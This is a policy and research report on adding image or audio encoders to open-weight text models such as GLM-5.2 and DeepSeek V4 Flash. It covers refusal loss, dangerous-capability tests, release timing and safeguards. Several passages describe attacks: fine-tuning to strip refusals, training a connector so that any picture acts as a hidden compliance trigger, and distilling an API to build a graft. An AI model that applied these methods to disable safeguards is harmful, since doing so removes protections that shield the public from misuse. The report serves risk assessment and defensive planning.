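Roh and colleagues report that adding a safety instruction to the prompt cut their damaged audio models' rate of harmful answers to near zero on one of their two tests of harmful requests. They also found that training only on data far from harmful content prevented the damage in Audio Flamingo 3, but not in Qwen2.5-Omni. The instruction is the easiest repair, but a low rate of harmful answers doesn't show whether the model is still useful. Anyone using it should also test the model on harmless requests that sound risky.

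All these repairs depend on someone choosing to use them. A company that runs a graft as a service can apply steering to every request, but a person who downloads the files can leave out the steering code, delete the instruction or go back to the unrepaired weights. The repairs can protect ordinary users from accidental failures and let a well-meaning builder publish a safer graft, but they don't restrain a user who wants harmful answers.

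### Refusal tests for the 2026 grafts

None of these studies tested any of the 2026 grafts onto GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash or gpt-oss. The scores the grafts' developers highlight, such as MMMU, measure how well the models understand pictures, not what they refuse. The developers may have run refusal tests privately, but without published results, anyone who downloads a graft has to guess what it will refuse when a prompt includes an image.

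A basic test would be cheap: send Zhang and colleagues' 1,974 requests to the graft with and without a blank image. At 500 tokens per answer and the 80 tokens a second reported for the uncompressed *GLM-5.2-VL*, the 3,948 answers would take about seven hours even if the model handled one request at a time. Sixteen H200s at $3.50 an hour each would cost just under $400 for that time. Long chains of reasoning would raise the cost, and running many requests at once would lower it. The answers without the image would also show whether the serving software and any compression had left the original refusals intact.

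A fuller test would add harmful pictures, since a blank image can't show whether the backbone recognises harm in images. It would also include harmless requests throughout. Without them, a combined model too cautious to use would look like a success, and testers couldn't distinguish a failure to recognise harm from a general shift towards answering.

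## Which tests of dangerous capability still count

A model's failure to refuse does harm only if the model can give useful help. Developers use capability tests to estimate whether it can. If the backbone is frozen, some of their findings logically hold for the graft too.

Write $C_{\text{text}}(D)$ for the best result that anyone can get on a dangerous task $D$ by typing to the backbone, and $C_{\text{graft}}(D)$ for the best result when they can also add pictures or sound. A user of a frozen graft can always leave the picture out, so

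$$C_{\text{graft}}(D) \ge C_{\text{text}}(D).$$

A model with added vision or audio can do every task at least as well as it did with text alone. It can do better if a picture or recording gives it useful information that the user couldn't have typed. So a high score on a text-only test stays worrying whatever anyone attaches to the model, while a low score is reassuring only for tasks that involve no looking or listening.

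If the builder tunes the backbone, the new model may be more or less capable than the text result indicates. Tuning can destroy abilities, as it did with Llama's mathematics, and training on specialised data can add knowledge the original lacked. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that people who modify open models can add harmful capabilities as well as remove safeguards.

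### Dangers that need no picture

Finding a flaw in software mostly means reading code, so text-only tests of hacking ability still apply almost in full after a model is given vision, audio or sensor input. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Adding vision to GLM-5.2 changes its hacking ability little, because the text model already had that ability.

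Much of the worrying knowledge in biology is also text. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, has 100 written questions about laboratory work with viruses that experts consider likely candidates for misuse. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares Reflection's first open-weight model with 12 others, reports a score of 60.7% for GLM-5.2. The median expert scores below 31%. Some practical steps also involve only text and code. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that leading models matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures but had more mixed results on tasks that needed biological creativity.

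Even for these dangers, the text result counts only if the testing showed the most the model could do. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task about getting past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI planned to launch refused the task outright, while a version without refusal training scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. A missing input can hide an ability in much the same way as a refusal.

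### Laboratory troubleshooting from photographs

Help with a failing experiment is the best-measured danger that depends on images. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical laboratory methods that could serve both medicine and misuse, but leaves out openly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct one and no others. Guessing therefore succeeds about once in 16 tries on the shortest questions and once in 1,024 on the longest.

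Reflection ran only 107 of the test's 279 questions, because the other 172 require images. GLM-5.2 came first among the 13 models with 56.4%, and human experts averaged 21.1% on the same questions. If someone adds vision to GLM-5.2 and it scores $s$ per cent on the image questions, its score on the whole test will be

$$\frac{107 \times 56.4 + 172\,s}{279} \approx 21.6 + 0.616\,s.$$

The published result is therefore compatible with a full-test score anywhere from 21.6% to 83.3%. SecureBio gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an earlier edition of the whole test, including images, and it scored 52.0%, more than any of the human experts. A GLM-5.2 graft would match that score by answering about 49% of the image questions correctly. This is only a rough target because the editions differ, but a text model that already leads on the written questions could plausibly reach it with good enough vision.

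Similar tests give an idea of how much vision would help on the image questions, though the actual gain is unknown. In *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 32.2% on the medical questions in MMMU-Pro without the pictures and 59.1% with them. Baseten's graft raised GLM-5.2's score on MMMU-Pro as a whole by 14.5 points, about half GPT-4o's gain. Vision can also help experts with work much more advanced than exam questions. When SecureBio's biologists showed GPT-5.5 two figures from unpublished research, it interpreted both correctly and assessed their significance.

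### People, places and screens

Baseten's graft sometimes recognised Stephen Hawking, which nobody could have predicted from a text-only test. Naming a celebrity does little harm, but to identify a stranger the model would need to have learned that person's face and name in training, or have access to a database that links them. A graft provides neither, so a face-search service is a much bigger threat to a private person's anonymity.

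A graft is better suited to working out where someone took a photograph. The encoder would have to detect road markings, plants and building styles, and the backbone may already have learned which countries have them. No developer of the 2026 grafts reports testing this. The closest evidence is the landmark quiz that DeepSeek's own vision model failed, but recognizing famous buildings is a poor test of locating an ordinary street.

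Satellite images could help someone choose a target or follow troop movements. If the user wants only labels, a specialist encoder can produce them without a language model. A graft would matter more if the user wanted to ask open-ended questions about an image and combine the answers with other documents.

A model that can operate a computer through its screen could commit fraud on ordinary websites and apps. Text-only tests don't measure this ability, but so far the grafts are bad at using a screen, while some freely available multimodal models are good at it. A model can also do many computer tasks without a screen by typing commands, which the text-only tests cover.

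### Tasks limited by physical skill

Knowing how to grow a virus is different from being able to do it. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes the gap between what AI can compute and what happens in the laboratory as a significant constraint. Neither a text model nor one with vision grafted on can do the physical work, so adding vision might seem to change nothing here.

Vision could still weaken the constraint, because part of physical skill is knowing what a result should look like and what to change when it looks wrong. To get help from a text model, a novice has to describe the contents of a dish in words a virologist would find useful, which takes some of the expertise the novice lacks. With image input, the novice can take a photograph instead, which doesn't require that expertise. An expert can already write the description, so image input probably helps beginners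 more.

The existing evidence can't settle this. Reflection gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus from the past. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero, and one Kimi user's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That is reassuring about planning, but the evidence is weak because so few people took part. Participants also did no laboratory work, so they had no failed experiment to photograph, and Kimi K3's image input could hardly have helped them.

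### A text model with a describer

A sceptic can object that none of this is new, because a text-only model could already work with pictures through a *caption pipeline*, in which a separate model describes the image and the language model reads the description. If the pipeline works nearly as well as a graft, the graft adds little danger, and the developer should already have been testing the pipeline.

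Pipelines of this kind are easy to set up. *I tried attaching eyes and ears to DeepSeek V4 Flash* (Morishige, August 2026) connected the text-only model to a small Nvidia model that takes images, sound and video and ran on a desktop machine. This required no training. Answering a question about a photograph took about three seconds, and transcribing a 16-second recording took eleven. Morishige then asked DeepSeek to repair a web page whose button stuck out past the edge of a box. DeepSeek took a screenshot, checked with the Nvidia model whether the button overflowed, and used the result to find the cause. For the final check, it compared the coordinates that the Nvidia model gave for objects on the screen. The grafts do worst at this kind of pointing, but a pipeline can use a separate model that does it well.

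To measure how much a pipeline helps, Huang and colleagues let the language model question a 7-billion-parameter image model for up to five turns. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Text only" means the model got the question without the picture.

| Language model and test | Text only | With a describer | With its own vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMMU-Pro | 29.4 | 49.9 | 56.7 |
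| GPT-4o, medical part of MMMU-Pro | 32.2 | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics with diagrams (MathVista) | 30.9 | 68.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o, competition mathematics (MathVision) | 28.8 | 32.8 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MMMU-Pro | 36.8 | 57.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1, medical part of MMMU-Pro | 36.0 | 58.7 | – |

GPT-4o is the useful case because the same model appears in all three columns. On MMMU-Pro the pipeline recovered

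$$\frac{49.9 - 29.4}{56.7 - 29.4} = \frac{20.5}{27.3} \approx 75\%$$

of what vision adds, which leaves 6.8 points that only direct vision provided. On the medical questions it recovered 68%, and on MathVista it did slightly better than GPT-4o's own vision. Little of this depended on special preparation. Huang and colleagues had trained the describer on 12,145 example questions, but with an untrained one GPT-4o still scored 49.1% on MMMU-Pro.

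GPT-4o's vision came from OpenAI's own training, so a cheap graft would probably have a smaller advantage over a pipeline, or none. Baseten's October graft on GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, while DeepSeek-R1, a much older text-only model, scored 57.2% with a describer. GLM-5.2 also scores higher than DeepSeek-R1 without pictures (42.3% against 36.8%), so with the same describer it would probably have beaten its own graft. This is an estimate, because the two teams used different test settings and neither ran both methods on the same backbone.

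A pipeline loses whatever the describer leaves out. When Morishige asked about safety equipment in a photograph of a building site, the describer listed two helmets and a vest. A model that saw the picture directly also noted that the vest had reflective strips and that fences hid the workers' shoes. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o got some questions right with its own vision but wrong when it had to rely on a describer. Huang and colleagues also dropped training questions that the models could not solve by talking to each other, typically because the picture was too complex or abstract to put into words.

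The pipeline may handle laboratory photographs poorly for the same reason. A general image model might describe a cell culture as "cloudy, with small round shapes" and omit the detail that a virologist would notice first. If nothing in the description points to that detail, the backbone won't query the image model about it. But a graft's encoder may be no better at detecting it. Only a test on such photographs can show which method does better.

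### What a graft adds to the danger

Someone who wants to do harm can use the best tool available, so the danger that a graft adds is its gain over the best alternative. For a dangerous task $D$, that is

$$M(D) = C_{\text{graft}}(D) - \max\{C_{\text{pipeline}}(D),\ C_{\text{native}}(D)\},$$

where $C_{\text{native}}$ is the result of the best natively multimodal open-weight model. With MMMU-Pro as a stand-in for general image understanding, Baseten's graft on GLM-5.2 gives

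$$M = 56.8 - \max\{57.2,\ 81.6\} = -24.8,$$

with DeepSeek-R1's pipeline as the first alternative and Kimi K3 as the second. A malicious user who wants good general vision should simply download Kimi K3.

The conclusion could differ for a particular danger. Kimi K3 is far ahead on MMMU-Pro, but on the written virology questions GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% and Kimi K3 50.5%. A graft that combined decent vision with GLM-5.2's knowledge might therefore beat Kimi K3 on laboratory photographs. It would be less likely to beat Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines that takes images and sound and scored 55.5%. With only 107 questions, each score has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the order of the three could be due to chance. The added danger looks small for now, mainly because models like Inkling exist. It would be larger if a developer released a text-only model that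 was clearly ahead of every open multimodal model in a dangerous subject.

Developers already justify open releases by comparing their models with those people can already download. Reflection rated Beam's effect on biological risk as limited because its abilities fall within the range of existing open models. Meta reasoned similarly in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), after finding that its Code World Model did no better than comparable open models on chemical and biological tests. This reasoning is sound if the comparison covers the ways people will use the model. Reflection's comparison covered only written virology questions, although Inkling and Kimi K3 could have taken the other 172 questions. Their scores on those questions would have set the baseline that any graft onto Beam would have to beat.

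### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined outsider could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They played this attacker by applying OpenAI's own training methods to the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

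They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero without changing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security exercises with access to a computer terminal.

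The biology training worked, partly because the model stopped refusing. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, and the trained model beat o3 on only one of the four internal biology tests, by one point. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web search. The hacking training achieved little. The model still did worse than o3 and, without hints, couldn't complete any of five simulated attacks on a network. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

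The worst-case result applies only to text, because the study did not cover image input. Wallace and colleagues replaced OpenAI's usual virology test, which includes pictures, with the VCT. Because gpt-oss accepts only text, they gave every model only the 101 questions that need no image. They assumed an attacker who could spend more than a million dollars on training but did not attach an image encoder, which a hobbyist later did to the smaller gpt-oss model for $20.50. The combined model handled images poorly, and a better one might not have changed the study's conclusion, since o3 also accepts images.

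The usual advice to developers has the same gap if they take it literally. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls it a crucial step to test what a model can do after adversarial fine-tuning. A connector can add vision without changing the backbone's weights, so a team could fine-tune the model extensively and still miss what happens when someone adds one.

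Wallace and colleagues also point out that when each release is judged against the last, a series of slightly more capable models can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. Grafts make this worse. Once Baseten had published GLM-5.2 with vision, the next developer could compare a release against it, even though Z.ai had never assessed that version.

### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

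Inkling already takes images and sound, so its developer, Thinking Machines, could test these inputs directly. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, it considered whether they might make a harmful ability easier to use, as well as whether the model was more capable than others. It gave Inkling harmful requests paired with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio. Four outside organisations tested the model before release, including FAR.AI, which examined weapons-related knowledge and hacking. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, and these did no better than existing open models on its tests of dangerous knowledge. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

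This matches how people will use the model better than OpenAI's study did for gpt-oss. But the company gives no scores, and it mentions images and audio only for the paired requests. Those test how the model responds to harmful content, not whether it could diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. Knowing whether it could would also help other developers, since Inkling is one of the models a graft would have to beat.

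### How a developer could test a graft before release

Before releasing a text-only model, a developer can add vision to it, as outsiders will after release, and run the tests that were impossible with text alone. This would mean attaching the best open encoder and training a connector. The developer could follow Baseten's published recipe, but should try several encoders, since published rankings can mislead. The training data should also include pictures from the dangerous field, such as laboratory photographs, because an attacker would use them.

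This test should use a backbone that doesn't refuse requests, like the one Wallace and colleagues made. Otherwise a low score might only mean that the model declined to answer. Since attackers can also tune the backbone, the team should train a second version with LoRA inserts and report the higher score.

Each image question then needs four scores:

1. the graft with the picture;
2. the graft without it, to show how much of the result comes from looking;
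3. the original model with a describer;
4. the best open multimodal model with the picture.

The added danger $M$ is the first score minus the higher of the last two. The VCT has 172 image questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, and a gap of a few points would be weak evidence of added danger. Measuring a gap that small reliably would take more questions.

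Later grafts will be better, and a developer can't take back the weights once they are released. Past progress is a poor guide to how much better, because Baseten's score for GLM-5.2 rose by only 1.8 points between July and October, while native models show that far higher scores are possible. Estimating how the backbone would do with perfect vision is a safer way to set the margin. Experts could describe everything relevant they see in each image, without interpreting it, and the team could give the model those descriptions instead of the images. Suppose a graft got 40% of the questions right and the expert descriptions raised that to 55%. The developer should base the decision on 55%, because better encoders and connectors could close most of the 15-point gap.

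Even without new descriptions, a developer can use the written questions to roughly estimate a model's score on the image questions. Human experts averaged 21.1% on Reflection's text-only questions and, according to Wallace and colleagues, about 22% on the original test with images. The two kinds of question therefore seem about equally hard for people who can see the images. If that also holds for models, GLM-5.2 with excellent vision would score about 56% on the image questions, the same as on the written ones. A developer with only text results could assume the two scores are equal until a test shows otherwise.

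### What the test would cost and miss

A developer that has just trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can easily afford the computing. Measuring each of the first three scores three times on 172 questions requires 1,548 answers. At 5,000 tokens per answer and the 80 tokens a second reported for the uncompressed *GLM-5.2-VL*, generating them takes about 27 hours on sixteen H200s and costs about $1,500. Both figures fall if the machine handles several questions at once. Even Lee and colleagues' whole set of connector experiments would cost only about $20,000.

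Expert time costs more than computing. Specialists have to write questions about photographs, check the answers, describe the pictures, and keep the material out of training data and away from people who might misuse it. Few such tests exist outside virology. An industry group or a government institute could build them once and share them with all developers, who would then pay only for the computing.

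The test would still miss inputs that the team didn't think of. Outsiders have attached encoders for proteins, body movements and places to language models, and each new type of encoder could add an ability that no image test covers. Wei and colleagues restored some of the virus knowledge missing from a DNA model. After less than one processor-hour of training on related viruses, it could model an excluded species about as well as harmless DNA, but it failed to generalise to more distant relatives. Nobody could have learned either fact by testing only the released version.

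Questions about photographs also cannot show whether a person at a laboratory bench would succeed. To test that, researchers would have to give novices a harmless experiment of similar difficulty and compare those who can show the model their results with those who can only describe them. This trial would measure the effect of image input directly, but it would take months and require a real laboratory, so it is more realistic as a shared study every year or two than as a step before every release.

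## What developers gain by withholding an input type

A developer that can't test image input properly, or dislikes the test results, may prefer to release the text model now and add image input later. How much this achieves depends on how long outsiders take to add image input themselves, and in the summer of 2026 they did so quickly.

### How one graft spread

Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June. The earliest firm date for an outside developer adding vision to the model is 19 July, the date on *GLM-Local-Vision Checkpoint (Mixed Dataset Step 1000)*. That checkpoint copied an earlier method, which its developer, 0xSero, credits to Harry Partridge, who wrote Baseten's account of it. The checkpoint had trained for 1,750 steps, which takes about 28 hours at its reported speed, so Partridge's account must have been public by 18 July, 32 days after Z.ai's release.

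0xSero seems to have worked from the description alone, which was enough to start a second project but not to match the first. Partridge's post invited interested readers to send a message, and Baseten's page has a contact form, so the files were probably not yet public. *fable-glm-vision*, 0xSero's connector for screen control, uses the batch size and learning rate that Partridge gave. But it converts image patches one at a time, whereas Baseten's connector merges them in groups of four, a step the write-up doesn't mention. 0xSero's version also missed nearly every target it tried to click.

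After Baseten posted its files, others could add vision to GLM-5.2 without training anything. QuixiAI's *GLM-5.2-Vision-GGUF* packages the graft for llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own computer. Few home computers could run this one, since GLM-5.2 takes up about 190 gigabytes even at two bits per parameter. 0xSero used Baseten's connector in *GLM-5.2-TR3-Vision*, the published version for four workstation cards. It generates about 71 tokens a second, compared with 82 for the text-only version, so 0xSero recommends the text-only version to anyone who doesn't need images. The Nvidia forum user who ported Baseten's graft to four desktop machines also started from the published files.

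a480 copied the method without the files, training a new connector for DeepSeek V4 Flash and crediting Baseten for "demonstrating this practical recipe". The first build uses the backbone that DeepSeek replaced on 31 July, as Willison notes in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026), so a480 probably began before then. A vision package for the replacement followed.

Several of these model cards carry no date, but their credits fix the order.

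| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 April | DeepSeek releases V4 Flash, text only |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2, text only |
| By 18 July | Baseten's method is public |
| 19 July | 0xSero's retrained connector reaches 1,750 steps |
| After Baseten's files | QuixiAI's conversion, the workstation and desktop ports, a480's graft |
| 31 July | DeepSeek updates V4 Flash, still text only |
| After 31 July | umans-ai adds vision to the updated model |
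| 21 August | DeepSeek offers its own image input through its API |
| 9 September | DeepSeek launches V4.1 Flash, with image input built in |

Credit became less accurate as the files moved. QuixiAI thanks five contributors and lists the image encoder under Baseten's name, but Moonshot AI, which made the encoder, isn't among the five. Someone who found a fault in the encoder, or wanted to check its licence, would have to trace it back through Baseten's card.

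### A 99-megabyte file

The vision part of *GLM-5.2-TR3-Vision* has 466,424,304 parameters. By a480's count, the encoder accounts for 416,866,032 of them, which leaves the connector with

$$466{,}424{,}304 - 416{,}866{,}032 = 49{,}558{,}272.$$

Baseten's layer sizes give exactly this number when the constants and the normalisation step are included. At two bytes per parameter, the connector is 99.1 megabytes. A 100-megabit-per-second home connection would download it in 8 seconds and Baseten's 757-gigabyte package in about 17 hours.

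Most users of GLM-5.2 don't need Baseten's whole package. Baseten left the backbone and the encoder byte-identical to the originals, so anyone who already has both needs only the connector and some software to join them. The connector also still works after some changes to the backbone. QuixiAI supplies one vision file for all the compatible compressed copies in its collection, and Fixie AI reports that its speech connectors keep working after someone fine-tunes the language model.

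If outsiders publish $m$ altered backbones and $n$ connectors, users can combine those $m + n$ trained parts into as many as $m \times n$ models. One of these might pair Baseten's connector with a copy of GLM-5.2 whose refusals someone has removed. The person assembling it wouldn't have to train anything, and neither Z.ai nor Baseten would have tested the combination.

### Releasing only the text model

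Write $t_{\text{text}}$ for the date of the text release, $t_{\text{own}}$ for the date when the developer adds images itself and $t_{\text{graft}}$ for the date of the first usable outside graft. Withholding images delays image input on that backbone by

$$\Delta = \min(t_{\text{own}}, t_{\text{graft}}) - t_{\text{text}}.$$

The delay was about a month for GLM-5.2. For DeepSeek V4 Flash it was at most 119 days, from April until DeepSeek added its own image input in August, and it was shorter if a480 finished first. The next delay will probably be shorter. Nobody had published a recipe for a backbone of this size when GLM-5.2 came out, but Lee and colleagues could reuse theirs on GLM-5.3.

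But withholding image input does delay good vision for longer, because the grafts are still far behind the best open multimodal models, especially at operating a screen. Z.ai added its own image input with GLM-5.4 in November, five months after GLM-5.2, and in the meantime outsiders had only graft-quality vision on a GLM backbone. That would delay someone who insisted on using GLM for an agent that commits fraud by clicking through websites, but not someone willing to use Kimi K3 or Qwen.

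The developer also gains commercially. By keeping its separate vision model closed, Z.ai could give away the text model and still charge for image input. Leaving out image input also saves on testing and may reduce the developer's legal exposure. These are sensible business reasons, but they don't make the released model safer.

### Offering images through an API first

On August 21, DeepSeek instead offered its vision model to API customers, charging for up to 384 tokens per image at V4 Flash's usual price. SiliconANGLE reported that the paid platform was the only way to use the model at launch. The same day, 0rand (2026) predicted on Nvidia's forum that the weights "could be dropped any moment". DeepSeek reportedly released them about ten days later.

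During those ten days, DeepSeek could see how people used its image input and block anyone who misused it. People who needed to keep their pictures on their own machines had to wait or use a graft. Nobody had much reason to choose the graft to save money, since a dollar covers about 18,600 images at the input price that Willison listed three weeks earlier.

A developer can run a refusal test or a set of laboratory-photograph questions before the API opens, and the computing would take hours or about a day on a large server. The API stage adds a record of real use, but ten days of it will mostly show ordinary customers trying things out. A person with a harmful plan can wait ten days for the weights, particularly when everyone on a public forum expects them to follow.

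An API stage may even help people build grafts. A customer could send in thousands of pictures, save the answers and use them to train a connector for the text-only weights. At the same price, sending 66,000 pictures, as many as Baseten used in July, would cost about $3.55, plus the charge for the written answers. The answers would also suit training the connector, because DeepSeek trained its vision model from V4 Flash, and Zhou and colleagues found that an audio connector worked better when the training responses came from its own backbone. A provider can forbid this in its terms and watch for bulk requests, but these look much like requests from a firm labelling its photo archive.

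The developer would learn more from a longer API-only stage, but other developers' open models keep improving, which limits how long withholding is useful. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models can complete tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can. If vision follows the same pattern, a company that never releases its image input openly would still keep a given level of ability out of open models for only a few months.

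### Restricting who can download

Gated downloads let a developer release the weights only to people it has checked. *Beyond the Binary* recommends this for models above a set danger threshold, and cites dbGaP and UK Biobank, two medical data collections that researchers need approval to access.

A gate of this kind works for medical records because nobody can recreate them from a description of the database, but a connector is easy to recreate. If a developer gates its image components and leaves the text backbone open, outsiders can replace the gated components for a few thousand dollars and use them with the backbone, which they couldn't have replaced for that amount. Baseten's contact form was in effect a gate like this, and 0xSero got around it, though badly, by training another connector.

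Gating the backbone is more effective. Z.ai did this temporarily with GLM-5.3, giving vetted security partners access before releasing it to the public. *Beyond the Binary* also suggests sandboxes, where researchers can use a model without receiving its weights. A sandbox blocks outside grafts too, as long as it doesn't let users feed in their own vectors and calculate how to improve them.

Restricting access to encoders could help for some kinds of input. It wouldn't matter for images or speech, because there are many open image encoders and Whisper is already widely distributed. A new encoder for virus genomes might have no good substitute, and then its developer would control what any language model could do with that data. Only the encoder's developer has this option, so a company releasing a text model can't count on it.

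### Licence terms

A developer could write a licence that forbids others from adding input types to its model. Z.ai gave up this option when it released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model. Z.ai also describes the release as having "no regional limits".

When Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, its licence denied the rights to the multimodal versions, which accept images, to people living in the European Union and companies based there, but let them use the text-only versions. They could still use products that others had built with the multimodal versions. Meta gave unpredictable European regulation, not safety, as its reason. It had made the multimodal versions by adding an image encoder and cross-attention layers to Llama 3.1, whose weights it left unchanged. Europeans could download Llama 3.1 too, so a competent team there could have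 repeated the work, at least roughly.

The usual objection to relying on licences is that they are hard to enforce. In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang expect responsible-use licences to have limited practical effect for this reason. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

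That objection doesn't fully hold for grafts. A licence won't stop a criminal, but it would stop a company like Baseten, which operates publicly and has customers and lawyers. Such companies are also the most likely to build a good graft and publish it, so a ban they obeyed could leave criminals with worse tools. But the same research would then probably go ahead on another backbone with a looser licence, and anyone could apply the published recipe to the restricted model. A ban might therefore keep grafts worse for some months, but most of the burden would fall on Baseten's customers and academic researchers.

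### Action by hosting sites

Nearly every graft described here is available on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, so Hugging Face could take them down. Srikumar and colleagues count content moderation by hosting services among the main ways to limit misuse of open models. Removal makes a file harder for casual users to find, but it does less to stop determined ones, because a 99-megabyte file is easy to keep and repost. Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (NVFP4)*, the model card for a smaller build of the graft, already appears under a second account, apparently as a simple re-upload.

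The site would also have to know what to remove. It lists 117 compressed versions of GLM-5.2 and 19 "finetuned" ones, and the second group includes *fable-glm-vision*, even though it changes none of the model's weights. The automated scanner that *Beyond the Binary* describes looks for security flaws such as hidden backdoors. Someone would have to run the complete model to find out whether the connector makes it better at reading charts or at diagnosing a failed virus culture, because scanning the connector's 50 million numbers would not reveal this.

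Companies that run models for customers have more control because, as Srikumar and colleagues point out, they can monitor use much as an application developer can. The full-size GLM-5.2 graft needs eight H200 GPUs, so most users will rent the GPUs or pay someone else to run the graft. Baseten's card includes ready-made files for running it on Baseten's own service, and a480 encourages users to ask their providers to offer the DeepSeek graft. Providers could watch for misuse as long as the models stay too large for ordinary hardware, though a customer who rents a bare machine and installs the software themselves is much harder to monitor.

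### OpenAI's rule on faces

A developer that keeps a model's weights can control who gets an input type and when, as OpenAI did with GPT-4V. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 could take images, but at first it gave image input to one partner, Be My Eyes, whose app describes the surroundings to blind people. Paying ChatGPT users got it about six months later.

OpenAI was especially concerned about the model identifying people, so it trained the model to refuse. Its September 2023 system card reported that the model refused more than 98% of requests to name a person in a photograph. The rule had a drawback, because blind users had good reasons to want descriptions of faces. But OpenAI could test the rule on a small group, apply it to everyone at once and relax it later. Customers couldn't attach their own encoder, because they had only the API.

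The case of Baseten's graft and the photograph of Stephen Hawking was different. Z.ai had no reason to write a rule about faces for a model that couldn't take pictures, and Moonshot AI had no say in how GLM-5.2 used Moonshot's encoder. Baseten could have trained the connector to discourage naming people, but it couldn't have made users keep that connector, and it learned that the graft could name people only after building it. OpenAI decided when image input arrived, what it could do, and how long to keep its rule. By releasing only a text model, Z.ai delayed image input by about a month and left the other decisions to others.

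### Safeguards that survive a graft

Since withholding an input buys so little time, a developer needs safeguards that still work once someone has added it.

The most promising safeguard is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. A connector passes on what is in a picture, but the knowledge needed to interpret it has to come from the backbone, as Hawking's name did. A model that never learned how to grow a dangerous virus can't diagnose a failed attempt from a photograph, however clearly the connector conveys the image.

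Filtering has limits, though. A user can supply the missing knowledge by putting a photo of a manual page in the prompt, much as they could paste in its text. An encoder can also add knowledge. This matters little for ordinary image encoders, but a protein or DNA encoder contains specialist knowledge that the backbone's developer had no chance to filter. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help with models already released.

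Machine unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge after training instead. If the knowledge is really gone, this protection still works after someone adds a new input type. If training has only taught the model not to use the knowledge when answering typed questions, image vectors might still bring it out. *Beyond the Binary* lists resistance to reactivation among the method's open questions, and tests with trained connectors could help study it.

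Resistance to fine-tuning sounds like the obvious defence against outside modification, but it addresses a different attack. *Beyond the Binary* describes two versions: Tampering Attack Resistance, which tries to make safeguards hard to train away, and Deep-Lock, which would encrypt the parameters so that only someone with a key could modify the model. Write $\theta$ for the released weights, $\delta$ for a change to them and $H$ for the harmful help the model gives on typed requests $t$. A successful defence guarantees that for every change in some set $\mathcal{A}$,

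$$H(f_{\theta + \delta},\, t) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a level the developer can accept. A graft with a frozen backbone has $\delta = 0$. It changes the input, so the quantity that matters is

$$H(f_{\theta},\, i_\phi(x), t),$$

where $i_\phi(x)$ stands for the vectors that a connector with weights $\phi$ makes from a picture $x$. The guarantee covers many altered models, but only with text as input. It says nothing about the original model with image vectors in the prompt, so a model could pass every fine-tuning attack its developer tried and still behave differently with a connector attached.

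A builder could also attack the model deliberately by training a connector to make the backbone comply with harmful requests. Any picture, even a blank one, might then act as a hidden instruction. None of the refusal studies covered earlier tested this. To guard against it, a developer would have to search for harmful input vectors as well as harmful weight changes when training and testing the defence. This is harder because the defence must also let the model respond normally to harmless vectors.

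A developer might instead try to prevent outsiders from calculating how to train a connector. DeepSeek's compressed release accidentally created this obstacle, and a480 overcame it by reconstructing the backbone. As long as people can run the weights on their own machines, they can probably find a way to do the calculation.

Safeguards outside the model don't depend on which inputs it takes. DNA suppliers can check orders regardless of whether the customer had help from a text model, a graft or a textbook. Banks can look for fraudulent payments, and the owner of a face database can limit who searches it. Companies that run grafts for others can also filter answers, because these are still text. Filters on typed requests are less useful, because the harmful part may now be in a picture. All these checks have to be good enough to catch people who are using AI to get past them.

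### The case for assuming every input

Some people think a developer should decide on a release as if outsiders will add every input that could matter. The main argument is that the decision is permanent, so the developer has to allow for better grafts later. *Beyond the Binary* warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

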